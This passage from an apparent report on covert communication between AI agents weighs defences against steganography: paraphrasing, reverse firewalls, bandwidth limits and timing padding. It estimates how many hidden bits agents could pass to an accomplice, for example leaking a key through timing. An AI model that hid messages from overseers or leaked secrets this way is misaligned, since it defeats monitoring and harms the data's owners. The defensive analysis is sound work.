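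Neither prompt did much against the codes based on meaning, and a better paraphraser wouldn't necessarily help. If a summary reveals nationality by describing a degree as a sign of overqualification, any rewrite that preserves this judgement also preserves the code. The overseer would have to remove the judgement, which it can do safely only if it knows which content the receiver needs. It would need the same knowledge to build a canonical interface.

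An overseer that suspects a particular code can aim the rewriting at it. In one setting in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), targeted rewriting reduced the accuracy of hidden messages by 58 to 72 percentage points but did not eliminate the channel. Agents can also adapt to rewriting. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), they still established covert communication when another model rewrote their messages from the first exchange onward.

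Anwar and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model to paraphrase messages. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap between receiver and sentinel, and penalised it whenever a rewrite changed the receiver's answer. On the coin-flip task with code words, the gap almost disappeared, mainly because the paraphraser made the hidden content readable to the sentinel. The receiver kept its advantage from the text, so this method helps an overseer understand a message but doesn't stop the hidden content from reaching the receiver.

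Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test for hidden reasoning. It has one model rewrite another's reasoning, trains one copy of a base model on the original text and a second copy on the rewritten text, and compares their performance. If the second copy does worse, the original may have contained useful hidden content. Anwar and colleagues object that both outcomes are ambiguous, because the copies may perform equally well if the hidden content survived the rewriting, and the second may do worse if the rewriting damaged ordinary content.

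Their evidence is limited to six codes that they planted in invented loan applications. They expect that codes which emerge during training may be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt.

### Rewriting without reading

Canonical interfaces and paraphrasers have to read the messages, so they can't be used when the agents encrypt what they send or the overseer isn't entitled to see it. In those cases, a cryptographic reverse firewall can still remove one place to hide a payload. It sits where data leaves a computer and protects the owner against software on the computer that may be leaking secrets, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from the outside world.

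ElGamal, a public-key encryption method, allows a simple version. The calculations use modular arithmetic, with a public number g and the receiver's public key h. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair

(g^r, m × h^r)

Subverted software could pick r so that the pair carries hidden bits, much like the subverted encryption that Bellare and colleagues studied. The reverse firewall picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by g^s and h^s, which gives

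(g^(r+s), m × h^(r+s))

This is a valid encryption of the same message, which the receiver decrypts as usual. The random number is now r + s, which the sender cannot control or predict. The firewall needs only the public key and gets no information about the message.

The sender can still hide a payload in the message m, which the firewall can't rewrite because it can't read it. To block this as well, a trusted program would have to put the message into canonical form before encryption. Re-randomising also requires an encryption method with suitable algebra. Ordinary web traffic mostly uses faster ciphers with a built-in check against tampering, so the receiver would reject a message that a firewall had changed.

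### Limits in bits per second

Builders of secure computers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they tried to stop programs with access to secret files from passing information to programs without that access. Millen (1987) explains that covert channels exist even where the access rules seem airtight, because a computer gives out information in other ways. For example, an error message that denies access to a file can itself be a signal. REJECT counts as one of the canonical interface's 17 outputs for the same reason.

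The US Department of Defense first published criteria for secure computers in 1983. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to apply them to covert channels. Some channels are easy to eliminate, but others arise because security levels share memory or processors, and giving each level its own share can leave much of the hardware idle. The guideline in the criteria therefore allowed some channels to remain but limited their speed.

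Developers were to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever they could, and slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less if possible. They also had to be able to audit any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second, but could ignore slower ones. Officials considered 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.

Gligor describes several ways to slow a channel. Many systems numbered new programs consecutively, so a receiver could start two programs and see from their numbers whether the sender had started another in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random made its capacity negligible and added almost no overhead. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clocks that programs can read, slowed one system by 5 to 6 percent. Dummy programs that interfered with a channel could remove up to about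 three quarters of its capacity, but they also slowed legitimate work.

According to the guide, an auditor generally can't discover what a sender leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it first. The auditor also can't tell real information from noise in the records.

Gligor also found the justification for the two limits weak, because the harm depends on what there is to steal. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes. If the key stays in use for eight hours, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. If the secret is a collection of 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second, five million times that limit, would take about 200 seconds to leak each image and would leak less than 0.2 percent of the collection in an hour. He considers that acceptable where an audit is likely to detect such long use.

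### A budget for a team of agents

The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose a team of ten agents sends 10,000 messages a day, or one every 8.6 seconds, and all ten are leaking to the same accomplice. Developers who follow Gligor's guide estimate a channel's speed under ideal conditions for the sender, so we assume the agents use every free choice they have.

If agents write 200-token messages in prose and hide 1.81 bits in each token, as Qi and colleagues did in fluent English, each message carries 362 hidden bits. If a fixed format leaves only a choice among 16 acceptable plans, each message carries 4 hidden bits. With the canonical interface and an error rate of 1.4 percent, a message carries at most 0.163 hidden bits.

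| What the agents may send | Hidden bits per message | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose of 200 tokens | 362 | One message | 2.2 days |
| A choice among 16 plans | 4 | 9 minutes | 200 days |
| Canonical routes with 1.4% errors | 0.163 | 3.8 hours | 13 years |

The interface protects the file well but not the key. It allows 0.163 hidden bits per message, or 0.019 bits per second. That is well below the rate the old guideline allowed developers to ignore, yet the whole key could leak in an afternoon. To keep the key safe for 30 days, the overseer would have to limit the team to fewer than 0.00085 hidden bits per message.

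Replacing the key often is more practical. The team sends about 417 messages an hour, which can carry at most 68 hidden bits through the interface. If the key changes every hour, about 188 of its 256 bits are still unknown when it expires, far too many to guess. This doesn't protect passwords and private keys that people can't easily change, or secrets that stay valuable, such as a diagnosis.

The overseer could also allow fewer messages. Halving the number would double the time needed to leak a file, but would also halve what the team can report. Unlike the square-root law, these limits don't depend on how well the sender imitates honest traffic.

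### Length and timing

The budget so far counts only the content of messages. An accomplice watching the network may be unable to read encrypted messages but can still see their length and timing.

If a message can have any of 1,024 lengths, its length alone can convey 10 bits. Compression makes this harder to control, because the compressed length depends on the content. The overseer can have a trusted program pad every message to one of four permitted sizes, which leaves 2 bits, or to a single size, which leaves none. But padding a 100-byte report to a kilobyte may cancel everything compression saved. The canonical interface has an advantage, because the length of each of its 17 messages reveals nothing beyond the message itself.

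The timing of a message can convey more hidden information than its content. Each agent on the team sends a message about every 86 seconds. If it may choose the exact second, that choice can convey 6.4 bits, compared with at most 4.09 bits for the canonical message itself. This extra channel cuts the time needed to leak the key through the interface from 3.8 hours to less than six minutes.

A trusted program can close the timing channel by holding each message until the end of a fixed 86-second interval. An agent can still signal by sending nothing, so the overseer has to count silence as an eighteenth output, which raises the limit from 4.09 to 4.17 bits per interval. A message that is ready at a random moment waits 43 seconds on average, so a job that passes through ten agents takes about seven minutes longer. This delay may not matter for overnight work, but it would for agents that are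 answering a customer.

Exceptions for useful prose can also use up most of the budget for hidden bits. Suppose the overseer sends 99 percent of the team's messages through the canonical interface and lets the other 1 percent through as ordinary text. The 9,900 canonical messages can carry about 1,600 hidden bits a day, while the 100 prose messages can carry 36,200, with room for the whole key in any one of them.
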